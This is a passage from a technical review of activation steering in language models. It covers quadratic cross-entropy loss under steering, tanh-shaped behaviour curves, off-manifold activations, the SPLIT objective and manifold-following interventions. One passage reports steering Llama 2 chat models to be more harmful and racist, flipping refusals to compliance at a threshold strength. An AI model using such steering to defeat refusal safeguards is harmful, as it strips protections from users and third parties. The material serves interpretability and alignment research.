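Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each context $c$, meaning the text so far, has its own activation, and a single matrix turns that activation into logits. There are no further layers and no normalisation. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation therefore shifts the logit of each token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$, where $M(z)$ is a fixed number for that token. If $v$ is a difference of means, $M(z)$ is the token's average log-probability after contexts that show the concept, minus its average after contexts that do not. The softmax then gives

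$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

so steering multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\alpha M(z)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

They also assume perfect training, which means that the unsteered probabilities $p(z \mid c)$ equal the true frequencies in the training text. Under that assumption the rise in cross-entropy is

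$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) = \sum_c \pi_c\left[\log \sum_z p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_c[M]\right]$$

where $\pi_c$ is the frequency of the context and $\mathbb{E}_c[M]$ is the average of $M$ over the tokens that really follow it. The slope of the bracket is the average of $M$ over the *steered* model's predictions minus the average over real text. At $\alpha = 0$ the two averages are equal, so the slope is zero and there is no linear term. As $\alpha$ grows, the slope rises at a rate equal to the variance of $M$, and so for small $\alpha$

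$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathrm{Var}_c(M)\,\alpha^2$$

The absence of a linear term does not depend on the simplified architecture. A perfectly trained model has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. If the slope were not zero, a small step in one direction or the other would lower the loss, so the model would not have been at its minimum.

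If a vector raised every logit by the same amount, the shifts would have zero variance and do no damage, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Steering does damage only by changing tokens' logits relative to each other, and mostly in contexts where the model is unsure of the next token. For example, suppose there are two possible tokens and their logit shifts differ by 1. If each token has a probability of 50%, the variance is 0.25. If one has a probability of 99.9%, the variance is about 0.001, so weak steering does about 250 times less damage.

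### A worked example

Suppose the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Each unit of $\alpha$ shifts their logits by 0, +1 and −1, respectively. The average shift is $0.2 - 0.1 = 0.1$ and the variance is $0.2 + 0.1 - 0.1^2 = 0.29$, so the quadratic rule gives an approximate loss of $0.145\,\alpha^2$.

| α | A | B | C | Exact loss | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
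| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 30% | 6% | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 55% | 42% | 3% | 0.147 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 32% | 67% | 1% | 0.585 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 6% | 94% | 0% | 2.05 | 2.32 |

The loss quadruples as the strength rises from 0.5 to 1, and again from 1 to 2. A strength of 0.5 raises perplexity by about 4% and a strength of 1 by about 16%, while a strength of 4 multiplies it by nearly 8. The quadratic rule is accurate up to about $\alpha = 2$ and then overstates the loss. By $\alpha = 4$ the model assigns almost all its probability to B, and each further unit of strength adds only about 0.9 to the loss, so the loss grows linearly.

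The example also suggests why multiple-choice scores can hold steady while perplexity is already rising. If the model always picks its most likely token, it picks A until B becomes more likely, at $\alpha = \ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 1.25$. In a benchmark of many such questions, each answer changes at its own threshold, so the score falls only as the strength passes these thresholds. The answers the model is most confident in change last. Cross-entropy changes with every shift in probability, including shifts too small to change an answer.

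### Why most tokens rise and then fall

One might expect steering towards joy to make every joyful word steadily more likely. In the simplified model, only the words with the very largest shift behave that way. The slope of a token's probability is

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,p_\alpha(z \mid c) = p_\alpha(z \mid c)\left(M(z) - \mathbb{E}_{c,\alpha}[M]\right)$$

where the last term is the average shift over the steered model's predictions. That average climbs steadily with $\alpha$, because steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with larger shifts. A token gains as long as its own shift is above the average and loses once the average has passed it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the resulting shape a bump.

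Suppose we add a fourth token, D, with a probability of only 1% but a shift of +2, and lower A to 69% to make room. As $\alpha$ increases, B rises from 20% to a peak of 54% at about $\alpha = 2.1$, then falls. D becomes as likely as B at $\alpha = 3$ and eventually takes nearly all the probability. A strong enough push therefore makes the tokens that the vector raises most dominate the output, even if they were very unlikely to begin with. This may partly explain why heavily steered models repeat a few words.

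Taimeskhanov and colleagues treat each concept as a separate group of tokens and assume that a token is more likely when the context belongs to its own group. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since abstract concepts rarely match a list of words. Under these assumptions, tokens outside the target concept reach their highest probability at lower strengths than tokens inside it. This leaves a range of strengths, which they describe as a sweet spot, where the target words are still becoming more likely and the model has not yet collapsed onto a handful of them. The position of the peaks depends on the context, so the best strength for one prompt may not suit another.

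### Why the loss levels off

In the simplified model, the loss grows without limit. In a real transformer it can't, because of the normalisation layers. If someone adds $\alpha v$ at one layer, the activation at the last layer is

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ collects everything that the later blocks add. Each block reads a normalised input, so its output stays within fixed bounds however large $\alpha$ becomes. Eventually $\alpha v$ dwarfs both $h$ and $R(\alpha)$, and the final normalisation layer, which discards length, passes on little more than the direction of $v$. The logits approach $W\,\mathrm{Norm}(v)$, where $W$ is the matrix that converts the last activation into scores. Nothing in that expression depends on the prompt.

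At this point the model produces the same distribution over next tokens whatever it has just read. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments with vectors for joy, the most likely tokens at a strength of 200 included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Increasing the strength further doesn't change the distribution, so the cross-entropy levels off at a high value. A full curve therefore looks like an S, with a flat start, a steep middle and a plateau. The plateau should begin once the added vector is several times as long as the activation. At a relative dose of 10, a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by 84° out of a possible 90°, so a larger dose can change its direction only slightly.

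### The check on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these shapes on eleven models, ranging from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others included several sizes of GPT-2 and Gemma 3, Llama 2 7B, and Mistral 7B. For each of twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy, they built a vector from 500 texts that showed the concept and 500 that did not. They measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

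The cross-entropy results fit the predictions best. In every model, cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength and flattened at large strengths in both directions. MMLU scores also fell as the strength grew, though the reported results cover only the "evil" vector. Token probabilities showed the expected rise and fall at middle and late layers. At early layers, this pattern appeared only partially, and the most probable tokens were often unrelated to the concept.

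The theory also implies that the probability of the target concept should follow an S-shaped curve, but the evidence for this is weaker. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say this prediction is true more often than false. Some curves rose early, dipped and rose again. For a vector for evil in Gemma 3 1B, they traced the early rise to the judge model, which had scored gloomy words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions removed most of the early rise. In other cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens over a range of strengths, and the text degenerated before the concept appeared.

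These tests confirm the shape of the curves but not the formula for their steepness. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compare $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(M)$ with a measured curve only in the simplified model. In the real transformers, the tokens that dominated at high strength had the most extreme values of $M$ only when steering was applied at the last layer. A parabola near zero is also weak evidence for this theory, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its minimum. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) had already reported an $\alpha^2$ trend from experiments, without a theory to explain it.

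### Why the target behaviour responds sooner

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They sort the possible answers to a question into good and bad ones and measure behaviour as

$$B = P(\text{good}) - P(\text{bad})$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Their first assumption is that steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the last layer's activation by a vector of length $\lambda\alpha$, with $\lambda$ a constant. They also assume that this change works as a linear classifier: for each unit of its length, it raises the logit of every good answer by at least $\Delta$ more than that of any bad answer. The odds of a good answer then grow by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta\lambda\alpha}$. Converting odds back to $B$ gives

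$$B(\alpha) \ge \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda\,\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\right)$$

where $B_0$ is the behaviour without steering. (The factor ½ comes from their proof. The theorem as printed omits it, which changes the fitted constants but not the shape.) The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and levels off at −1 and 1.

How quickly the behaviour responds to steering depends on its starting value, $B_0$. At $\alpha = 0$ the slope of the bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda(1 - B_0^2)$. The slope is greatest when $B_0 = 0$, which describes a model that behaves well half the time. If training has suppressed the behaviour to $B_0 = -0.99$, the slope is 50 times smaller. In that case, weak steering barely changes the behaviour, just as it causes little damage.

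The S-shape has good independent support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) assume that each unit of steering strength adds a constant amount to the log-odds of a concept, which produces the same curve. They put up to 128 examples of a persona, such as a narcissist, in the prompt and asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. Their fitted formula predicted Llama 3.1 8B's answers at strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98 over five personas. The effects of the examples and the steering added up in the log-odds, so a small increase in either could suddenly switch the model from one persona to the other. Von Rütte and colleagues also saw a tanh-shaped rise in the presence of a concept.

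Under Wolf and colleagues' assumptions, strong enough steering produces a good answer to any prompt, even one designed to provoke a bad answer. But this requires the classifier to label every answer correctly. They also prove a version of this guarantee that allows the classifier to mislabel a few very unlikely bad answers. This version holds only up to a maximum strength, because steering also makes the mislabelled answers exponentially more likely.

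### Why random noise lowers accuracy

To analyse capability, Wolf and colleagues consider questions unrelated to the target behaviour. There is no reason to expect a vector for refusing harmful requests to push the model towards either a right or a wrong answer to a question about international law. They therefore assume that steering adds random noise to the logits of the most likely answers.

Suppose a question has two equally likely wrong answers, each with a starting weight of 1, and steering raises one's logit by $x$ relative to the right answer and lowers the other's by $x$. Their combined weight changes from 2 to $e^{x} + e^{-x}$, which is about $2 + x^2$ for small $x$. The linear terms cancel, but the total still grows because one weight rises more than the other falls. The wrong answers gain 0.01 in combined weight at $x = 0.1$ and 1.09 at $x = 1$, so a push ten times as strong does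 about a hundred times as much harm.

The general result is an upper bound on the probability of the right answer, which starts at $P_0$ without steering:

$$P(\alpha) \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)\,k\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda\sigma\beta)^2\alpha^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise, $\beta$ depends on the question, and $k$, which is at most one half, measures how loose the bound is. The bound holds with probability $1 - 2/T$, where $T$ is the number of possible answers. This probability is 80% for ten candidate tokens but only 50% for a question with four options, so Wolf and colleagues treat the remaining cases separately when they average over a whole test.

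This bound is tight only for questions that the model almost always gets right. For a question that it answers correctly 60% of the time, with $k = 0.4$ and $\lambda\sigma\beta = 0.5$, the bound is 79% at zero strength and does not drop below 60% until $\alpha$ reaches about 3.5. Up to that point, the theorem does not rule out that steering improves the answer. The cancellation also holds only on average. On any one question, the noise may happen to shift the model toward the right answer, and a small intervention will then help.

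At very high strength, the noise determines every answer. With $N$ options the average score approaches $1/N$, or 25% for MMLU, so scores should rise on questions where the model had done worse than chance. The plateau caused by normalisation also leads to 25%, because a model whose output no longer depends on the prompt gives the same letter every time. Checking whether the steered model's choices still vary from question to question could distinguish the two causes.

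### What Wolf and colleagues measured

Wolf and colleagues ran their experiments on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B and repeated some on Llama 3.1 8B. They made the base models less harmful and less racist, and the chat models more harmful and more racist. They built each vector from 128 pairs of texts and added vectors at between 9 and 20 layers at once. They measured behaviour with 100 harmful instructions and 100 racist statements, and capability with a set of programming tasks and 100 questions from each of three MMLU subjects.

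Behaviour followed a tanh-shaped curve in all four combinations of model and behaviour. The probability of the right answer on MMLU peaked near zero strength and fell parabolically on both sides, as did the chat model's programming score. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour from mostly unwanted to mostly wanted, with a loss of capability described as modest.

They also tested the assumptions directly. The size of the change in the logits grew in proportion to $\alpha$, as long as $\alpha$ was not too large. Among the ten most likely tokens, which together held over 90% of the probability, the logit changes relative to the right answer roughly followed a bell curve whose width also grew in proportion to $\alpha$. This reasonably supports the noise assumption on these questions, although three MMLU subjects are a narrow sample.

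The estimated and fitted constants agree less well than the shapes of the curves. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\Delta\lambda$ at 0.1 to 0.4 from the activations but needed values of 0.5 to 3 to fit the behaviour curves. For $\lambda\sigma\beta$, the direct estimates were 0.1 to 0.4 and the fitted values were 0.33 to 0.66. Both behaviour and capability therefore changed faster than expected from the measured activations. A prediction of the capability loss based on activations alone, without a benchmark, could be several times too low, because the loss depends on the square of $\lambda\sigma\beta$.

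The smooth behaviour curve for harmful instructions is also an average, taken over 100 instructions. The model always chose its most likely token in these tests, so its response to each instruction switched abruptly from refusal to compliance (or back) at a particular strength. That strength varied between instructions, so the average looks gradual.

### How steep the curve is, and whether it is smooth

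The coefficient in an $\alpha^2$ law varies greatly with the direction of the push. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of a loss along different directions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for four behaviours at three layers each. In each of the 36 cases, the most sensitive direction found had at least 50 times the curvature of the least sensitive, and in one case 3,727 times. The loss was the negative log-probability of a single target word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, so these figures describe sensitivity in general and not lost capability. But the main term in the curvature formula is the same variance of logit shifts that governs cross-entropy, so the damage to capability probably varies just as much between vectors of equal length.

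*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines damage as the average squared change along features other than the target. In Qwen2.5 14B, this quantity had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. A quadratic law implies a straight-line relation between accuracy and a squared change, so these correlations are consistent with one. They are not strong proof, because any two quantities that change steadily with steering strength will correlate closely.

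Another possible explanation for the slow start is that damage begins only past a threshold. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports experiments that gradually moved activations just after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output hardly changed within large regions of activation space but changed sharply at the borders between them. These borders became sharper with more training and in larger models. If steering works the same way, it does little damage at a single token until it pushes that token's activation across a border.

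Abrupt changes at the borders of stable regions are compatible with a smooth average curve, just as the abrupt flips of single instructions were. Tokens lie at different distances from the nearest border, so more of them cross as the push grows. A parabola fitted to weak steering could still badly underestimate the damage at a strength where many tokens cross at once. However, the experiments on stable regions covered changes after the first layer, while most steering happens near the middle of the model.

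### The best strength

If the benefit grows in proportion to the strength and the cost with its square, some strength between zero and collapse must be best. Let the benefit be $0.2\alpha$ and the cost $0.05\alpha^2$, in the same units. The net value is

$$0.2\alpha - 0.05\alpha^2$$

which peaks at $\alpha = 2$ with a value of 0.2 and returns to zero at $\alpha = 4$. Beyond 4, steering does more harm than good. In general, a benefit of $g\alpha$ and a cost of $k\alpha^2$ give a best strength of $g/2k$ and a break-even point at exactly twice that. At the best strength the cost has already consumed half of the benefit. Halving $k$, for example by finding a less damaging direction, doubles both the best strength and the net value there.

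The real benefit levels off as the intervention gets stronger, which lowers the best strength. If the benefit is $0.4\tanh(\alpha/2)$, which has the same initial slope of 0.2, the peak moves to about 1.3 and the break-even point to about 2.6. For a heavily suppressed behaviour, the benefit and damage curves both start flat, so a weak intervention may gain nothing, and the best choice may be either a fairly strong one or none at all.

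These numbers also depend on how much accuracy a developer will give up for a given change in behaviour, which no theorem can determine. Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoid the question with a two-step rule. A developer first finds the strength at which the model visibly breaks down, for instance because a few tokens take all the probability or the output no longer depends on the prompt. Below that strength, the developer then picks the setting that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a fixed limit. Raj's procedure, which limits lost accuracy, is a variant of the second step. Developers still have to run this search, though the theory narrows it.

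### Does steering always hurt?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from their theorem that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". For a perfectly trained model, measured by cross-entropy on its own training distribution, this is true at every strength. The slope of the loss is zero at $\alpha = 0$ and never decreases as $\alpha$ increases, because its rate of change is a variance, which cannot be negative. The loss also cannot fall below its starting value when $\alpha$ is negative, so no value of $\alpha$ improves the model.

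Real models meet these conditions only approximately. If training has left a small slope $b$, the change in loss is $b\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}V\alpha^2$, where $V$ is the average variance, and a push in the right direction lowers the loss by up to $b^2/2V$. With $V = 0.29$ and a slope of 0.01, the largest possible improvement is less than 0.0002, which is too small to notice. The U-shaped curves in all eleven models suggest that the leftover slope is small on general web text, but it can be larger on a special selection of text. For example, sentences about weddings contain more wedding words than a model should expect in general, which would explain the improvement that Turner and colleagues saw on them.

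*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar exception. It compares methods for making Qwen3.6-27B more honest or compassionate against a malicious baseline. Under two of the methods, stronger steering towards compassion lowered cross-entropy, though it stayed well above the aligned model's. Under another method, cross-entropy rose. A model behaving maliciously presumably already performs below its best, so its loss need not start at a minimum.

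Benchmark scores fit the theorem's conditions even less well. Training minimises next-token prediction error over a large body of text, and the settings that achieve this need not maximise the score on MMLU or grade-school arithmetic. The score can therefore have a nonzero slope at zero strength, in which case a weak push in the favourable direction raises it until the quadratic damage outweighs the gain. Reversing the vector turns the linear gain into a loss but leaves the quadratic damage unchanged, which would explain why the small gains that Yang and colleagues saw on MMLU disappeared when the vectors were reversed.

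## Does steering fail because it produces activations the model never saw in training?

The quadratic law for weak steering depends only on training having brought the model's loss close to a minimum, so it doesn't explain what goes wrong inside the network. A popular explanation is that strong steering produces off-distribution activations, which are unlike any that arise on ordinary text, and that the later layers process these badly. Experiments support this explanation for large interventions and for loss of fluency. It is plausible but largely untested for the loss of knowledge and reasoning at the steering strengths people use.

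### A straight push out of a curved region

According to this explanation, ordinary activations lie in a thin, curved region of activation space called the activation manifold (a manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly of many dimensions). Training adjusted the later layers only on activations from that region, so it did not constrain what those layers do elsewhere. Steering adds a multiple of a fixed vector, which moves an activation along a straight line. Because the region is curved, a large enough multiple moves the activation outside it.

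Suppose the normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and the steering vector points along the circle at the spot where the activation sits. After a push of length $t$, the activation's distance from the circle is

$$\sqrt{1+t^2} - 1 \approx \tfrac{1}{2}t^2$$

where the approximation holds for small $t$. A push of 0.1 ends 0.005 away from the circle, a push of 0.2 ends 0.02 away, and a push of 1 ends 0.41 away. The off-distribution explanation can therefore produce a slow start too, just as the theories based on a loss minimum do.

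The explanation that steering fails by producing unfamiliar activations makes two predictions of its own. Interventions of equal size should do less damage if they keep activations closer to the region they normally occupy, and moving a steered activation back towards that region should repair some of the damage.

### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, gave the explanation an explicit mathematical form. They took pairs of answers to the same prompt, one showing the target behaviour and the other its opposite, such as an enthusiastic and a scathing review of a restaurant. If the model gives these answers the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

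$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Preference measures how much more likely the model is to produce one answer than the other. Utility measures how likely it is to produce either of them instead of something else, such as gibberish. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the enthusiastic review from 0.3 to 0.18 and that of the other answer from 0.1 to 0.02. Preference for the enthusiastic review doubles from 1.10 to 2.20, even though the model is now less likely to write it, and utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39.

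Utility in this sense is narrower than capability. It falls when a steered model writes an equally good review in different words, and it doesn't include any test of the model's knowledge or arithmetic.

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with questions about psychopathy, questions about power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Xu and colleagues varied the strength $m$ (their symbol for $\alpha$) of seven interventions: three steering vectors, two direct edits to one weight matrix, and two LoRA updates, which are compact changes to the same matrix. All seven gave similar curves. Preference rose almost in a straight line at first, then levelled off. Utility peaked near $m = 0$, declined on both sides and settled at a lower value.

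The similarity is less surprising than it looks, because a weight edit also moves activations. If an edit changes a layer's weights by $m\,\Delta W$ and its constant term by $m\,\Delta b$, the layer's output shifts by

$$\Delta h = m\,(\Delta W\,h + \Delta b)$$

A steering vector is the special case in which $\Delta W$ is zero, so every token gets the same shift.

### The validity curve

To explain these shapes, Xu and colleagues assume that each activation has a validity between 0 and 1, meaning how reliably the later layers can process it, and that validity falls with distance from the manifold. They model the average validity at strength $m$ as

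$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_+)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $m_+$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far it can move before validity drops, and $p$ sets how steeply validity drops after that. Negative strengths have their own three numbers. Preference and utility then follow

$$\text{preference} = (a\,m + b)\,D(m) + c, \qquad \text{utility} = u\,D(m) + c'$$

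where $a$ measures how closely the steering vector lines up with the direction for the target behaviour, and $b$, $c$, $u$ and $c'$ are further constants. Steering thus adds to preference directly, through the term $a\,m$, but affects utility only through validity.

With $m_+ = 0$, $L = 16$ and $p = 1$, the formula gives these values:

| m | Validity D(m) | m·D(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
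| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The last column shows how much steering adds to preference. This peaks at $m = 4$, where validity has already fallen by half. A strength of 8 adds no more preference than a strength of 2 and leaves only a quarter of the validity, so there would be no reason to steer past the peak.

The formulas fit closely across the 42 combinations of model, method and dataset. $R^2$, the share of variation that a fitted curve accounts for, ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 for utility and from 0.83 to 0.99 for preference. For preference, 36 of the 42 values were 0.95 or higher.

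### What a good fit is worth

Such fits are weak evidence for a manifold because the formulas are so flexible. Across both sides of zero, the preference formula has nine adjustable parameters and the utility formula has eight, or eight and seven if the two halves of each curve must meet at zero. At large $m$, the product $m \cdot D(m)$ scales as $m^{1-2p}$, so the preference formula can match a curve that collapses ($p > 1/2$), levels off ($p = 1/2$) or keeps rising ($p < 1/2$).

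A curve of the same form can also be derived without assuming a manifold. Wolf and colleagues assumed only that steering adds random noise to the logits. Their upper bound on the probability of a right answer can be rearranged into a constant times $1/(1 + \alpha^2/L)$, which is $D$ with $m_+ = 0$ and $p = 1$. Their curve describes a probability and the utility curve describes log-odds, so they differ in detail, but the general shape doesn't require activations to leave any particular region.

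Xu and colleagues ran a stricter test, checking whether curves fitted on one set of prompts predicted the results on another. For steering vectors, the utility curves predicted the new results well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. Preference curves were less reliable. Curves for weight edits sometimes failed completely, with an $R^2$ as low as −12.03, which is far worse than guessing the average every time. One possible reason is that the edits were trained on the same answers used to fit the first set of curves. The decline in utility under a steering vector seems to be a regular property of the model and the vector, so any explanation has to account for it.

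Xu and colleagues assume that the decline in utility comes from activations leaving the manifold. They estimated $L$ from that decline and interpreted it as the rate of departure, but they did not measure how far any activation was from the normal ones. Their interpretation is circular unless someone measures the departure separately.

The position of the peak is a free parameter, which causes a related difficulty. Slight steering sometimes raised utility, and one proposed explanation is that the unsteered activation may not lie exactly on the manifold. But unsteered activations on ordinary prompts define which activations count as normal. A simpler explanation would be that the loss still has a small slope at zero steering strength.

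Their utility formula also assumes that features are not entangled. It omits a term for how far the steering vector points along whatever direction supports competent answers, because they take this term to be roughly zero. If features overlap, the term is not zero, and steering one way would harm utility more than steering the other. Separate constants for positive and negative $m$ could hide this difference, so the good fit is not evidence against entanglement.

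### The SPLIT training objective

From the division into preference and utility, Xu and colleagues derived a way to train interventions, which they call SPLIT. Let $\ell_+ = -\log P_+$ and $\ell_- = -\log P_-$ be the model's losses on the two answers. Training minimises

$$\lambda_+\ell_+ + \lambda_-\ell_- + \gamma\,\max\bigl(0,\; \theta - (\ell_- - \ell_+)\bigr)$$

The first two terms protect utility by keeping both answers likely, including the unwanted one. The last term penalises the intervention only while the preference, $\ell_- - \ell_+$, is below a margin $\theta$. The constants $\lambda_+$, $\lambda_-$ and $\gamma$ balance utility against preference.

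For steering vectors on AxBench, SPLIT gave the highest scores on both models. On Gemma, its average concept score was 1.85 out of 2, against 1.70 for RePS, an earlier method that also trains on preferences. Its combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency was 1.65, against 1.56 for RePS. On Qwen, the combined scores were almost equal, at 1.65 and 1.64. RePS scored slightly higher for weight edits and LoRA on Gemma. With only eight test prompts for each of ten concepts, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

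SPLIT seems to modestly improve the trade-off on these tests, though none of them covers abilities unrelated to the target. Its objective also has no term for distance from normal activations. Its success shows that training for both quantities at once helps, but that would be true whatever causes utility to fall.

### Steering along the curve

A more direct test compares interventions that follow the curved region with interventions that cut across it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which formed a loop in calendar order. They then replaced the model's activation with points between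 two answers, either along the curve or along a straight line. They repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint of some paths, the total probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single day. This is unsurprising, because if the days sat evenly on a perfect circle, the midpoint between Thursday and Sunday would lie only 22% of the radius from the centre and would not be especially close to any day.

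To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the answer probabilities that the model produces without intervention. They then averaged the distance from that curve along each path, using

$$d(p, q) = -\log\sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
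| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Outputs along the straight line were on average 2.8 times as far from natural outputs as those along the curved path. A similar difference appeared in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the predicted car was blurred or its position was ambiguous, while the curved path moved it smoothly up the hill.

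Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. This suggests that natural outputs come from normal activations, but the search covered only 32 of the 4,096 dimensions, and those 32 were derived from the same normal activations, so it could not have found a path through the rest.

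Both paths in these experiments end at the same normal activation, so the experiments compare the routes rather than different steering strengths. Ordinary steering keeps adding to an activation and has no such endpoint. The tasks also have a known order and one-word answers. Wurgaft and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether refusal or sycophancy has a comparable geometry.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, tried the same four tasks with curves that a network learned from the model's outputs, without a label for each prompt. They claim that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned, but explicitly not that a true one exists. Their paths gave more natural outputs for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4, but less natural ones for letters and ages. On all four tasks, though, the paths reached the intended answer with higher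 probability than the alternatives did, so a path can evidently be better at reaching the target without staying more natural on the way.

Curvature can also produce side effects that look like ordinary uncertainty. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution's mean and spread. The researchers then steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 in both cases. Steering in a straight line made the predictions much too spread out when their mean reached 500, while steering along the curve mostly preserved the spread.

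This is a clear case of steering one property and disturbing another, but the model's predictions can also spread widely without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, without any steering, the predictions also widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. Some of the activations that straight steering produces may therefore resemble those that occur when the model is naturally uncertain, and the later layers may process them just as they learned to in training.

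### Moving steered activations back

If unusual activations cause the damage, making them more normal should undo some of it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from ordinary web text. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic examples of its training data. After adding a steering vector, they mixed the activation with an equal share of random noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result resembled a normal activation but kept much of the steered content.

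In Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the correction made text more fluent at the same level of the target concept, both for 500 randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features and for three personality traits. Weaker steering would have moved the results along the old trade-off curve between fluency and the target concept, but these results lay beyond it, so the correction did more than weaken the steering. In a test on positive sentiment, the correction helped most when the added vector was longer than the average activation (a relative dose above 1).

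This is probably the best evidence that off-distribution activations cause some of the harm, but it concerns fluency. The examples that Luo and colleagues print for an "evil" persona also come from a setting where even the corrected text scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The correction itself raised the language model's loss when they applied it to unsteered activations, by 0.05 in the base version of Llama 8B and by 0.09 in the chat version, which means perplexity rose by about 5% and 9%.

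Such a correction also has a more basic limit, because the diffusion model works on one token's activation at a time, without access to the rest of the text. It can supply a normal activation but not necessarily the right one. If someone replaces the activation for "Monday" with the activation for "Thursday", the new activation is normal and the later layers process it without difficulty, but the answer is wrong. Steering can therefore destroy information while keeping activations within the normal region, and restoring fluency would not recover that information.

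*From Directions to Regions* (2026) offers smaller-scale evidence of the same kind. It divides the activation space of Gemma 2 2B into thousands of local regions and steers towards the centre of one. Moving an activation part of the way to the centre scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centre to the activation as if it were a steering vector scored 0.124. A centre is a position, and adding one position to another can easily produce a point outside the range of both. For sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions, adding scored higher (0.195) than moving part of the way (0.177), but the difference is small compared with the variation between features.

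### How far an activation can move before the output changes

The off-distribution explanation also requires later layers to respond differently to normal activations than to unusual ones, and experiments with small disturbances suggest that they do. In *Interim research report* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel changed the activation of a passage's last token early in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on the late layers and the output. They found a plateau around real activations, a range in which small changes had almost no effect.

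*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compared real activations with random points that followed the same overall distribution and with artificial activations built from sparse-autoencoder features. It measured how far each activation could move before a late layer changed by a fixed amount. Real activations were surrounded by plateaus, regions where movement had little effect on that layer. The random points and artificial activations had no comparable plateaus. An activation can therefore match the overall statistics of real ones and still lack their tolerance to small changes.

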